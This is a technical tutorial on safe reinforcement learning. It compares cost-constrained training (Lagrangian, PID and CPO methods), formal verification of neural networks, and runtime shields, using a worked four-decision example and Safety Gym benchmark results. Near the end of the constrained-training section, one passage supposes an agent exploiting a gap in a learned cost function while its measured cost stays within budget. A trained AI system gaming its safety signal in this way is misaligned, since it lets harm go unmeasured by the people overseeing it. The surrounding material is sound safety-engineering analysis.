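# Combining constrained reinforcement learning, formal verification and runtime shields

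## What cost constraints, formal proofs and runtime shields each guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring in the most reward overall. This process doesn't guarantee safety, either while the agent learns or afterwards. One reason is that an agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them do harm (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Subtracting a penalty from the reward for unsafe actions can make them rarer, but it doesn't rule them out.

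Constrained reinforcement learning writes a limit on expected harm into the training objective. Formal verification proves mathematically, usually by machine, that the trained system has some stated property. A runtime shield checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. People who work on these techniques all speak of guarantees, but they mean quite different things by the word, so anyone who combines the techniques needs to know what each one guarantees.

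### Policies and Markov decision processes

The standard description of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each state, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state after an action. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

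The policy is the rule the agent learns for mapping what it observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In modern systems, a neural network usually computes it. Some policies use only the current state. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), defines policies more generally so that they can use the whole history of the run, which matters for safety.

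Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation E averages over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability.

An MDP can represent the environment the agent learns in, whose probabilities the agent cannot observe directly. It can also be an environment model, which an engineer writes to give a proof or a shield a description of that environment to work from. This model may differ from the environment itself.

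### A chain of four decisions

A small example, adapted from Könighofer and colleagues, illustrates the differences. An agent makes four decisions in a row. Each time, it can choose A, which is harmless and gives no reward, or B, which gives a reward of 1 but leads to failure with probability 0.1. Failure ends the run, but the agent still receives the reward for choosing B. The original example has the same probabilities but no reward for B; the reward gives the agent a reason to take the risk. The probability of failure over the four decisions must not exceed 0.1.

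An agent that maximizes only reward always chooses B. Over four decisions, it fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, more than three times the limit. Choosing B twice gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is still too high. Choosing it once gives 0.1, which is exactly the limit, so any policy that chooses B at most once meets the requirement.

Some other policies also keep the failure probability within the limit of 0.1. Each choice of B adds 1 to the reward and 0.1 to the expected number of failures, and a run can fail only once. So for any policy, the expected reward equals the expected number of times the agent chooses B, and the failure probability is a tenth of that. Always choosing B earns 3.44 on average and fails with probability 0.344. The 0.1 limit therefore caps the expected reward at 1. The techniques differ in which of the policies within the limit they accept.

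### The cost budget: a limit on an average

A constrained MDP, or CMDP, is an MDP with a second signal, the cost, alongside the reward. The task becomes:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γ꜀ᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

C is the cost, γ꜀ is its own discount factor, and d is the cost budget, the limit on expected total cost. For the four-decision chain, the designer sets the cost to 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, does not discount it, and sets d = 0.1. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that a cost of this kind makes the expected total essentially the probability of failure. In the chain, the expected total cost equals that probability exactly.

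The budget limits only the average over runs. For example, a policy might choose B at the first decision with probability 0.29 and A otherwise, then repeat its first choice to the end. Its failure probability is 0.29 × 0.344, just under 0.1, so it satisfies the constraint, and its expected reward of about 0.997 is almost the best possible. But in 29 runs out of 100, the agent chooses B every time and fails with probability 0.344. That may be acceptable to an operator who counts crashes per thousand trips, but probably not to a passenger on one of those 29 trips.

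Even an optimal policy can meet a budget on expected cost and still exceed it on some runs. *ProSh* (2025) gives an example of a small CMDP with a budget of 0.5 in which the best policy picks between two actions with equal probability. Its expected cost is exactly 0.5, but one of its possible runs exceeds the budget. Optimal policies often randomise in this way to use their full budget.

Discounting loosens the limit further. Goodall and colleagues warn that a policy can lower its discounted cost by delaying violations. Suppose the chain's designer had used a (deliberately low) cost discount factor of 0.7. An agent that chooses A twice and then B twice would have an expected discounted cost of 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.09 × 0.7³, or about 0.08. This is within the budget, even though the agent fails with probability 0.19.

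Constrained reinforcement learning needs only a cost signal and experience to learn from, not a written model of the environment. Many algorithms try to meet the cost limit by adjusting a penalty on cost during training, and the policy can exceed the limit while that penalty settles.

### Proofs about the trained network

Once training stops, the policy is a fixed function f from inputs to outputs, so one can try to prove properties of it. A network property consists of a region X of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs, and it holds if f(x) lies outside U for every x in X. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the verification problem in this form, where the answer is No if any allowed input produces an unsafe output and Yes otherwise. For a driving policy, X might contain all sensor readings that place an obstacle closer than ten metres, and U might contain the command to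 accelerate.

Testing can't settle such a question when the region contains infinitely many inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how verifiers instead search for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. If they can show that none exists, this proves the property for the whole region. The most studied property, local robustness, comes from image recognition and requires a classifier to give the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one.

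For the four-decision chain, imagine a network with two inputs, the number of the decision and a flag that switches to 1 once the agent has chosen B. It has two outputs, a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. A useful property would be: for every input with the flag at 1, A scores higher than B. (With so few possible inputs, one could simply try them all. A proof becomes necessary when the inputs are continuous, as sensor readings are.)

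If the property holds, the agent chooses B at most once, and the failure probability is at most 0.1. The bound on failure relies on facts that are not in the network: B fails one time in ten, the flag works, and nothing else causes failure. If B's true failure rate were 0.2, the proof about the network would still be valid, but the system could fail twice as often as the requirement allows. Proving a claim about the closed loop, meaning the policy and its environment running together over time, therefore requires a model of the environment as well as the network.

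A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe under the stated assumptions. A sound method can still fail to confirm that a safe system is safe. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that tools often save time by computing bounds on a network's output instead of exact values; if the bounds are loose, the tool may fail to confirm a true property. A valid proof may also not apply to the deployed system if its assumptions do not hold there. For example, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) formulates the usual verification problem for a theoretical network with real-number parameters, but the computer running the deployed network rounds them.

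### Shields: a check on every action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two forms of shield. One acts before the agent decides, giving it a list of the actions that are safe in the current state to choose from. The other acts after the agent decides, replacing the chosen action with a safe one if it is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. A step at which the shield replaces the agent's choice is an override. Control engineers call such shields safety filters or run time assurance.

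Either way, the shield has to intervene early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The shield must therefore keep the car out of every state from which going over is unavoidable. Engineers work out those states from an environment model and a safety specification, generally before the agent starts.

The specification is often a formula of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "always from now on" and F means "at some point", so "the agent never fails" becomes G ¬fail. Shields mostly enforce safety properties, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. "The water tank never holds less than one litre" is a safety property, and so is "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". "The drone eventually reaches its destination",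 F destination, isn't one, because no finite stretch of flight proves it false. A shield that enforces only "never collide" would allow the drone to stay on the ground and never reach its destination.

Where some risk is unavoidable, Goodall and colleagues write the requirement as Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − ε, which means the formula φ must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. Setting ε to 0 means requiring safety with probability 1. The four-decision chain has ε = 0.1, so its requirement is Pr(G ¬fail) ≥ 0.9.

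Turning that formula into a rule for single actions takes some care. Könighofer and colleagues built the chain to show this, by asking whether the shield should allow B at the second decision. If the shield always forbids B, the agent never fails but never earns anything. Their own shields allow B whenever the agent could still keep its risk from that point on within 0.1. B passes this test at all four decisions, because the agent could always choose A from then on. An agent that takes B every time is therefore never blocked, and it fails with probability 0.344.

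The rule that does enforce the requirement depends on the agent's earlier choices. It allows B if the agent hasn't chosen it yet in this run, and otherwise allows only A. Könighofer and colleagues regard such rules as conservative, because they restrict the agent for past risks even when nothing went wrong, and as hard to compute in general. In the chain, the rule doesn't lower the maximum expected reward, because a single B already reaches the cap of 1.

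Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield sound if every policy it admits is safe, and optimal if it also admits every safe policy. The shield that forbids B is sound but far from optimal. A shield is called permissive if it rarely blocks safe behaviour, and much of the technical work on shields aims to make them more permissive while keeping them sound.

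The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer knows about the environment, as Goodall and colleagues set out. Exact knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics supports a hard guarantee or a precise probability. A cautious model that includes everything the environment might do supports a worst-case guarantee. A model learned from data supports a statement that holds with high confidence, or only one calibrated by experiment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observe that existing techniques typically assume known dynamics, which practitioners seldom have.

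### The guarantees side by side

| | Cost budget in training | Proof about the network | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | While the agent learns | After training, before use | At every decision, in training and in use |
| What it quantifies over | An average over runs | All inputs in a region | All behaviours of an environment model |
| What it requires | A cost signal and experience to learn from | The network's parameters, an input region, a set of unsafe outputs | A safety specification, an environment model, the current state |
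| Form in the four-decision chain | Expected number of failures at most 0.1 | A scores higher than B whenever the flag is 1 | Allow B only if the agent has not yet chosen it |
| What remains possible when it succeeds | Single runs far over the budget | Failure through a series of permitted outputs, or on an input outside the region | Failure through something the model leaves out, or within the tolerated ε; a safe agent that never finishes its task |

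*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes shielding as often more rigorous than CMDP methods. That is a fair comparison of their guarantees, but the shield's guarantee depends on a model of the environment. If the model is wrong about something, the shield is wrong about it at every decision. CMDP methods train the agent under a cost budget, using the costs it actually incurs. The agent can therefore learn about a danger that the model's author missed, provided the danger occurs during training and the cost signal registers it.

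### Where the ideas come from

The techniques come from different fields. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the CMDP to Eitan Altman's 1999 work, which showed that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time, though it may have to be randomised. Exact methods for verifying neural networks are more recent. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* cites Katz and colleagues (2017) for networks built from piecewise-linear functions.

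Shields come from the study of reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. Bloem and colleagues proposed in 2015 to synthesise a shield automatically and attach it to such a system, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning two years later. Könighofer and colleagues point to an older, related idea in supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in 1987. In that theory, a high-level controller may disable certain actions of the controllers below it. Könighofer and colleagues also credit Fulton and Platzer with reaching similar ideas independently in 2018, using a theorem prover.

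Alshiekh and colleagues described safety research in reinforcement learning and in formal methods as complementary but mostly isolated from each other. Shielded learning was first applied to computer games and, according to Könighofer and colleagues, has only recently reached robotics and autonomous driving.

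## Training a policy under a cost budget

The designer of a constrained MDP chooses a cost signal and a budget d. Training then pushes the expected total cost towards d or below, but it doesn't constrain harm that the signal doesn't measure. It's therefore worth working out what this constraint guarantees before choosing an algorithm to satisfy it.

### Choosing the cost and the budget

The simplest cost is 1 at any step where the agent does something unsafe and 0 at every other step. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) uses this cost by default in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks meant as a common test for constrained algorithms.

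Without discounting, a budget on this cost also limits the probability of failure. This follows from Markov's inequality, which states that a nonnegative quantity X reaches any k > 0 with probability at most E[X]/k. Let X be the total cost of a run. A run with at least one failure has X ≥ 1, so the probability of such a run is at most E[X], which the budget keeps at or below d. The failure probability equals the expected cost in the four-decision chain, but it can be much lower than the budget where runs continue after a failure. For example, a robot that breaks ten vases in one run out of 100, and none in the others, has an expected cost of 0.1 but a failure probability of 0.01.

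A budget of 1 or more puts no limit on the failure probability, and published experiments often use such budgets. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set limits between 25 and 200 for episodes of 1,000 steps. With a limit of 25, a robot may touch a hazard 25 times in every episode and still comply. Markov's inequality does restrict the extreme cases, since at most a quarter of the episodes can contain 100 or more unsafe steps. Such a limit may be acceptable if the robot only scuffs its bumper, but not if it hits people, so readers need to know the budget to interpret a claim that an agent "satisfied its constraint".

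Discounting weakens the bound further. With a cost discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 300 adds only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, to the discounted cost. A policy that fails at step 300 every time would therefore meet a discounted budget of 0.05. Markov's inequality still limits the probability of failing by step T to at most d/γ꜀ᵀ. For d = 0.1, this limit is 0.27 at step 100, and from about step 230 it exceeds 1 and gives no information.

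If episodes have a fixed length, it is easiest not to discount the cost, as in the experiments of Ray and colleagues and Stooke and colleagues. Otherwise the cost discount factor should be so close to 1 that γ꜀ᵀ stays near 1 for as long as safety matters. *ProSh* notes that practitioners often discount cost less than reward for this reason. However, with two different discount factors, the best policy may depend on the history of the run, whereas most algorithms search only for policies that depend on the current state alone.

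Very small budgets make it hard to estimate whether a policy meets the limit. Suppose d = 0.001, the policy's true cost is exactly at the limit, and the algorithm estimates the cost from batches of 100 episodes. About nine batches in ten contain no failure, so the estimate is 0. In the remaining batches it is usually 0.01, ten times the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) handles sparse costs by adding a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The combined cost rises before a failure occurs, and it overstates the true cost, which leaves a safety margin. In the paper's tests, the added term almost completely made up for the algorithm's approximation errors.

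The designer also has to decide whether different harms share a budget. Safety Gym reports a cost for each kind of hazard and an overall cost, and Ray and colleagues used a single constraint covering all hazards in their experiments. A single constraint lets the agent trade one harm for another, such as more collisions for fewer broken vases. A CMDP can set a separate limit on each cost, which rules out that trade.

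### The Lagrangian method

Linear programming solves a CMDP exactly if the environment has few states and known transition probabilities. The unknowns are how often the policy visits each state-action pair, and expected reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies. Goodall and colleagues put the practical limit between 10,000 and 100,000 states, which excludes almost any task with continuous sensor readings.

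For larger problems, one could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe region. The robot incurred massive costs with a penalty coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

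The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. Its objective is:

L(π, λ) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] − λ (E[Σ γ꜀ᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] − d)

Here π is the policy and λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the price of one unit of expected cost. With equal discount factors, a fixed λ leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is R − λC. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total costs to get an estimate Ĵ of the expected cost.
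2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ − d)), where η is a step size. The price goes up while the policy is over budget and down while it is under.
3. Improve the policy by one step of any standard algorithm, using the new price.

The method is simple to add to existing code because almost any algorithm fits into the third step. Stooke and colleagues train a separate cost critic, a network that estimates future cost, because an estimate of R − λC becomes outdated whenever λ changes. They also divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, since a large λ would otherwise cause huge changes to the policy.

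The right multiplier λ depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the required λ ten times larger, so a step size that works for one task may be far too small for another. Stooke and colleagues removed most of this sensitivity by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With that change, learning curves were nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

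### The multiplier in the four-decision chain

Write N for the expected number of times the agent chooses B in the chain. Its expected reward is then N and its expected cost 0.1N, and the budget caps N at 1. The Lagrangian becomes:

L = N − λ(0.1N − 0.1) = N(1 − 0.1λ) + 0.1λ

If λ is below 10, the bracket is positive and the best response is always to choose B, which makes N as large as possible and fails with probability 0.344. If λ is above 10, the best response is never to choose B, which is perfectly safe but earns nothing. At exactly 10, every policy scores the same, including those over budget. No value of λ makes a policy with N = 1 the only best choice.

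The highest value of L that any policy can reach falls from 3.44 at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 10, then rises again. This minimum of 1 equals the best reward within the budget, so the theory still holds here. The multiplier method finds the right λ, but λ alone is not enough to identify the right policy.

Suppose the agent finds its best response at every iteration, λ starts at 0 and η is 1. Always choosing B exceeds the budget by 0.244, so λ rises by 0.244 each time and passes 10 after 41 updates. If each update used 100 episodes, there would be about 1,400 failures by this point. The agent then stops choosing B, λ falls by 0.1 to 9.904, and the agent goes back to always choosing B. From then on, the agent avoids B for two or three iterations after each iteration in which it always chooses B.

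In the long run, the rises of 0.244 in always-B iterations must balance the falls of 0.1 in the others, so always-B iterations make up 0.1/0.344, or 29%, of the total. This gives the mixture from the previous section, which always chooses B in 29% of runs. The average over iterations meets the budget, but no single iteration produces a policy that is both within the budget and useful. An engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets one of the extremes. Saving policies from many iterations and drawing one at random for each episode would meet the budget, but only by recreating the mixture.

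### Damping the oscillation

Real training moves the policy gradually, so the jumps turn into waves. In the chain, treat N as a quantity that training can adjust smoothly. The policy update pushes N up at the rate 1 − 0.1λ, and the multiplier grows at the rate η(0.1N − 0.1). Differentiating the first expression and substituting the second gives:

N″ = −0.01η(N − 1)

This is the equation of a spring without friction. As long as N stays within the limits of its range, it oscillates around 1 indefinitely, and λ follows a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag in the cost and multiplier curves of neural network policies. The curvature of the reward and cost functions generally damps the oscillation somewhat, but the chain has no damping because both functions are linear in N.

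Their remedy comes from control engineering. The standard update sums past violations, which an engineer would recognise as integral control. A PID controller adds a term proportional to the current error and a term for its rate of change:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

Δ is the current excess Ĵ − d, and I is the running sum of the excesses, with a floor at zero. D is the rise in cost since the last iteration, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. In the chain, the proportional term adds the missing friction, −0.01K_P·N′, to the right-hand side of the spring equation, so the swings die out. The derivative term raises the multiplier while costs are rising, even before they reach the limit. The integral term is still needed because it removes any violation that would otherwise persist after everything else has settled.

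Stooke and colleagues tested these controllers in Safety Gym, where the plain Lagrangian method overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. In their tests with a simulated four-legged robot, raising K_I alone removed the oscillation, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the reward. Adding the proportional term kept costs steady at moderate values of K_I without that loss. It also reduced the total excess cost over training for nearly every K_I below 0.1 in the four tasks where they measured it, with four runs per setting. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200.

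These methods don't guarantee that a policy stays within budget during training. Existing convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many over-budget policies before the penalty takes full effect. The PID controller reacts faster, but Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of it for later work.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

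Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy to stay close to the budget, not only the final one. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), solves a small constrained problem from scratch at each update instead of carrying a multiplier over from the previous one.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the cost of a new policy before running it. CPO estimates it from data on the current policy πₖ:

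estimated cost = J_C(πₖ) + (1/(1 − γ)) · E[A_C(s, a)]

J_C(πₖ) is the expected discounted cost of the current policy. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s, compared with the current policy's average in that state. The expectation uses actions from the new policy but states from the current one, so the estimate is accurate only while the two policies visit similar states. CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most δ. This divergence is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. Among the policies in the trust region whose estimated cost is at most d, CPO picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

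Achiam and colleagues prove that the true expected cost of the next policy then satisfies:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is the basis for describing CPO as safe throughout training. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, however, its second term is 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.001, the permitted overshoot is 1.4, which is too large to be useful for a budget of 0.1. Tightening the trust region helps slowly, because the overshoot is proportional to the square root of δ.

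The bound concerns the discounted expectation, so the earlier caveats about late failures and bad individual runs still apply. It also assumes that the algorithm knows the expectations and solves each update exactly. The working version instead uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, estimates all of them from samples, and shrinks the proposed step until the sampled constraints hold. If the policy is so far over budget that no step in the trust region would fix it, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost.

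In the chain, a trust-region method could in principle settle on a useful policy. For instance, choosing B with probability 0.26 at every decision gives a failure probability of 1 − (1 − 0.026)⁴ = 0.1 and an expected reward of 1. A method that starts from never choosing B can choose it slightly more often at each step and stop when the failure probability reaches the limit. The Lagrangian method may also pass through this policy, but its objective does not keep it there.

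Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a multiplier method on simulated robots, ranging from a point that moves in a plane to a humanoid with 102 state variables. They ran five random seeds for the point robot and ten for the others. CPO brought costs almost directly to the limit in every task, while the multiplier method often corrected too much or too little. In one task, the multiplier method kept a four-legged robot roughly within its limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350. Costs then spiked because running required a larger multiplier, and the multiplier did not increase fast enough. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations by the point robot but could cut its reward substantially.

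### Benchmark results

These comparisons used a handful of tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a larger common set of 18 constrained environments, which combine three robots, three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box) and two densities of hazards. The layout changes at the start of each episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments with three seeds each. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, are standard algorithms that ignore cost. The scores below are relative to PPO, which gets 1 on every measure. "Violation" is the cost above the budget at the end of training, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

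| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

By the end of training, the Lagrangian methods had removed about 98% of the excess cost, but their agents earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained reward. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the hazards often lie between the robot and its goal. CPO earned much more reward but left more than half of the excess cost. This result surprised Ray and colleagues, and it reverses the ranking in the CPO paper, whose lead author was Achiam. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety-Gymnasium* that CPO's approximations can produce bad updates. This is a plausible explanation, but the benchmark scores don't show how much of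 the result it accounts for.

The cost rate counts all the harm done during training, which is what matters when the agent learns in the real world. But Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a training run that alternates between very safe and very dangerous policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

Safety Gym depended on a software interface that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite as Safety-Gymnasium, adding robots, speed limits, camera input and tasks for several agents, and released 16 algorithms with it. *ProSh* (2025) compares algorithms on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three seeds each and budgets of 5 or 10. Two of the algorithms it compares, a plain Lagrangian method and a PID version, build on TD3, which learns from stored past experience. CPO, FOCOPS (another trust-region method) and PPO-Saute, which tracks a budget within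 each episode, learn only from fresh experience.

The plain Lagrangian method, CPO and FOCOPS broke the cost limit in all six tasks. The PID Lagrangian method broke it in every task except the one where a simulated two-legged cheetah has to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. In the tasks where a small car or a point robot has to reach a goal, CPO and FOCOPS still exceeded the limit after many steps, though with the point robot their costs stayed much closer to it than those of the Lagrangian methods. PPO-Saute stayed within the limit throughout, but earned very little reward in both goal-reaching tasks.

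*ProSh* introduces its own shielding method and compares it with algorithms run on a software library's default settings. Multiplier methods need careful tuning for each environment, so a specialist might well get better results from them. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of using trust regions rather than multipliers, because the Lagrangian methods reused old experience and the trust-region methods didn't. Still, the broad pattern agrees with the 2026 assessment by Goodall and colleagues that methods such as CPO satisfy constraints more reliably and that multiplier methods often violate them during training. The Safety Gym scores remain a counterexample to any general ranking. With any of these algorithms, it is sensible to assume that the final policy may exceed its budget until fresh test episodes show otherwise.

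### Limits on more than the average

An average can hide rare episodes with very high costs. The figures below, from *Saute RL* (2022), summarize the total cost per episode while a simulated car learned to reach goals among hazards. For example, a 99% quantile of 64 means that about one episode in 100 had a total cost of at least 64.

| Algorithm | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
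| Unconstrained | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with conditional value at risk | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Saute RL | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID version had the lowest mean cost of the three methods that limit only expected cost, but the worst 99% quantile of all the methods compared. Task scores were close, between 2.72 and 2.96 with standard deviations of around 0.5, so the safer methods lost little performance on this task.

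A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, rather than over all episodes. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds some threshold. Both guard against a policy that has an acceptable average cost but a few terrible episodes, and they help most when harm varies widely between episodes.

CVaR adds almost nothing when the only cost is a single failure that costs 1. If the failure probability p is at most α, the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs is p/α. Requiring CVaR to be at most 0.5 at α = 0.1 is therefore the same as requiring p ≤ 0.05, which the designer could have done by lowering the budget. CVaR also cannot distinguish the mixture that always chooses B in 29% of runs from a policy that chooses B exactly once, because over all runs the total cost of each is 1 with probability 0.1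 and 0 otherwise.

Other constraints apply at each step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot arm, where a low average is not enough because exceeding the limit even once can damage the hardware. They add that such hard limits are difficult to learn and that engineers often enforce them with external safety filters.

A per-step limit needs care when harm builds up over a run. Capping the expected cost of each decision in the chain at 0.1 would permit B every time, as did the shield that checked each decision separately. Dividing the budget equally gives 0.025 per decision, which allows B with probability 0.25. The failure probability is then 0.096 and the expected reward is 0.96, so equal division wastes very little here, though it would waste a lot if one decision mattered far more than the rest.

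The strictest version requires the total cost to stay within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1. Saute RL aims for this by adding the unspent budget to the state and reshaping the reward accordingly. The table shows that it can work well, though the implementation isn't perfect. At most 1% of its episodes had any cost, but the mean cost of 0.22 implies that those episodes averaged at least 22.

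Almost-sure limits can also be too strict. If a failure costs 1 in the chain, keeping every run's cost within 0.1 means never choosing B. The designer can instead assign a cost of 0.1 to each choice of B, whether or not it leads to failure. An almost-sure budget of 0.1 then allows exactly one B, as the history-dependent shield in the previous section did. But the designer must know the risk of B in advance to set this cost, whereas an agent trained under an expected-cost constraint can learn the risk from experience. *ProSh* makes a related point with its small example of a randomised optimal policy. Both a classical shield and a budget on every run exclude that policy, because one of its two actions leads to a run over the limit.

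### When an expected-cost budget is the right tool

Many real harms can be budgeted. Stooke and colleagues mention wear and tear on a robot's parts and surroundings. Energy use and the number of hard braking manoeuvres per thousand kilometres are similar. One trip can use slightly more than its share as long as the total stays within plan. For these harms, a limit on the average is the actual requirement, and a rule that blocked every action that caused any such harm would be needlessly restrictive.

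Constrained training needs no environment model, so the designer only has to recognise harm when it happens, which is usually much easier than predicting how it will come about. Computation scales as it does in ordinary deep reinforcement learning. CPO trained policies with thousands of parameters in 2017, and Ji and colleagues now offer tasks with camera images as the only input.

Ray and colleagues argue that keeping cost separate from reward is valuable in itself. A designer can state an acceptable accident rate in advance, but cannot know before training which penalty would produce it. A cost function may also carry over to new tasks. The reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but the rule "do not physically strike a human" applies to both.

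They also address an objection from alignment researchers that someone still has to write the cost function and may forget a harm or reward the wrong thing. They answer that techniques for learning rewards from human feedback can also learn costs. This makes the cost easier to specify, but a learned cost can also be wrong, and if the agent finds a gap in it, the measured total cost will still be below d.

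## Verifying the trained network

A policy can satisfy its constraints in every test episode and still act dangerously in a situation that never came up in testing. A verifier can check such situations without running them if an engineer can describe them as a set of inputs and specify which outputs would be wrong.

### From a requirement to a precondition and a postcondition

Safety requirements usually start out as sentences, such as "don't steer towards a nearby wall". To verify a requirement, an engineer turns it into a precondition, which specifies the inputs it applies to, and a postcondition, which the network's output must satisfy for all those inputs. If the network receives distance readings, the precondition might be that the left-hand reading is between 0 and 0.2 metres, and the postcondition that "turn left" doesn't get the highest score.

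Verification only works for requirements about things that the network's inputs express directly. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, so a requirement about pedestrians has no obvious precondition if the policy sees camera images. One workaround is to put a second network in front of the policy to generate the image from a few meaningful numbers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof about the combined network covers only the images that the generator can produce.

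Many verifiers return "sat" (satisfiable) when they find a counterexample and "unsat" when they prove that none exists, so "unsat" is the desired result.

### A proof by hand

Suppose a network controls a pump that fills a water tank. Its input x is the water level as a fraction of the tank's height, and its output u is the amount of water to add in the next minute, as a fraction of the tank's volume:

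u = relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 0.5)

The function relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each relu is one neuron, so this network has two. The pump can deliver at most 0.6 per minute, so we must prove that u ≤ 0.6 for every x between 0 and 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, pushes the range of inputs through the network one operation at a time:

1. relu(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so relu(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
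3. Multiplying by −2 gives a range from −1 to 0.
4. Adding the two terms gives a range from −1 to 1 for u.

These bounds are correct, but an upper bound of 1 doesn't prove that u stays below 0.6. The bound is too high because the calculation treats the neurons as if they could receive different values of x. It combines relu(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, with relu(x − 0.5) = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5.

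The verifier can now split the problem at x = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, the second neuron outputs 0. This leaves u = x, which is at most 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, the second neuron outputs x − 0.5. This gives u = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is again at most 0.5.

The two cases cover every allowed input, so u never exceeds 0.5 and the property holds.

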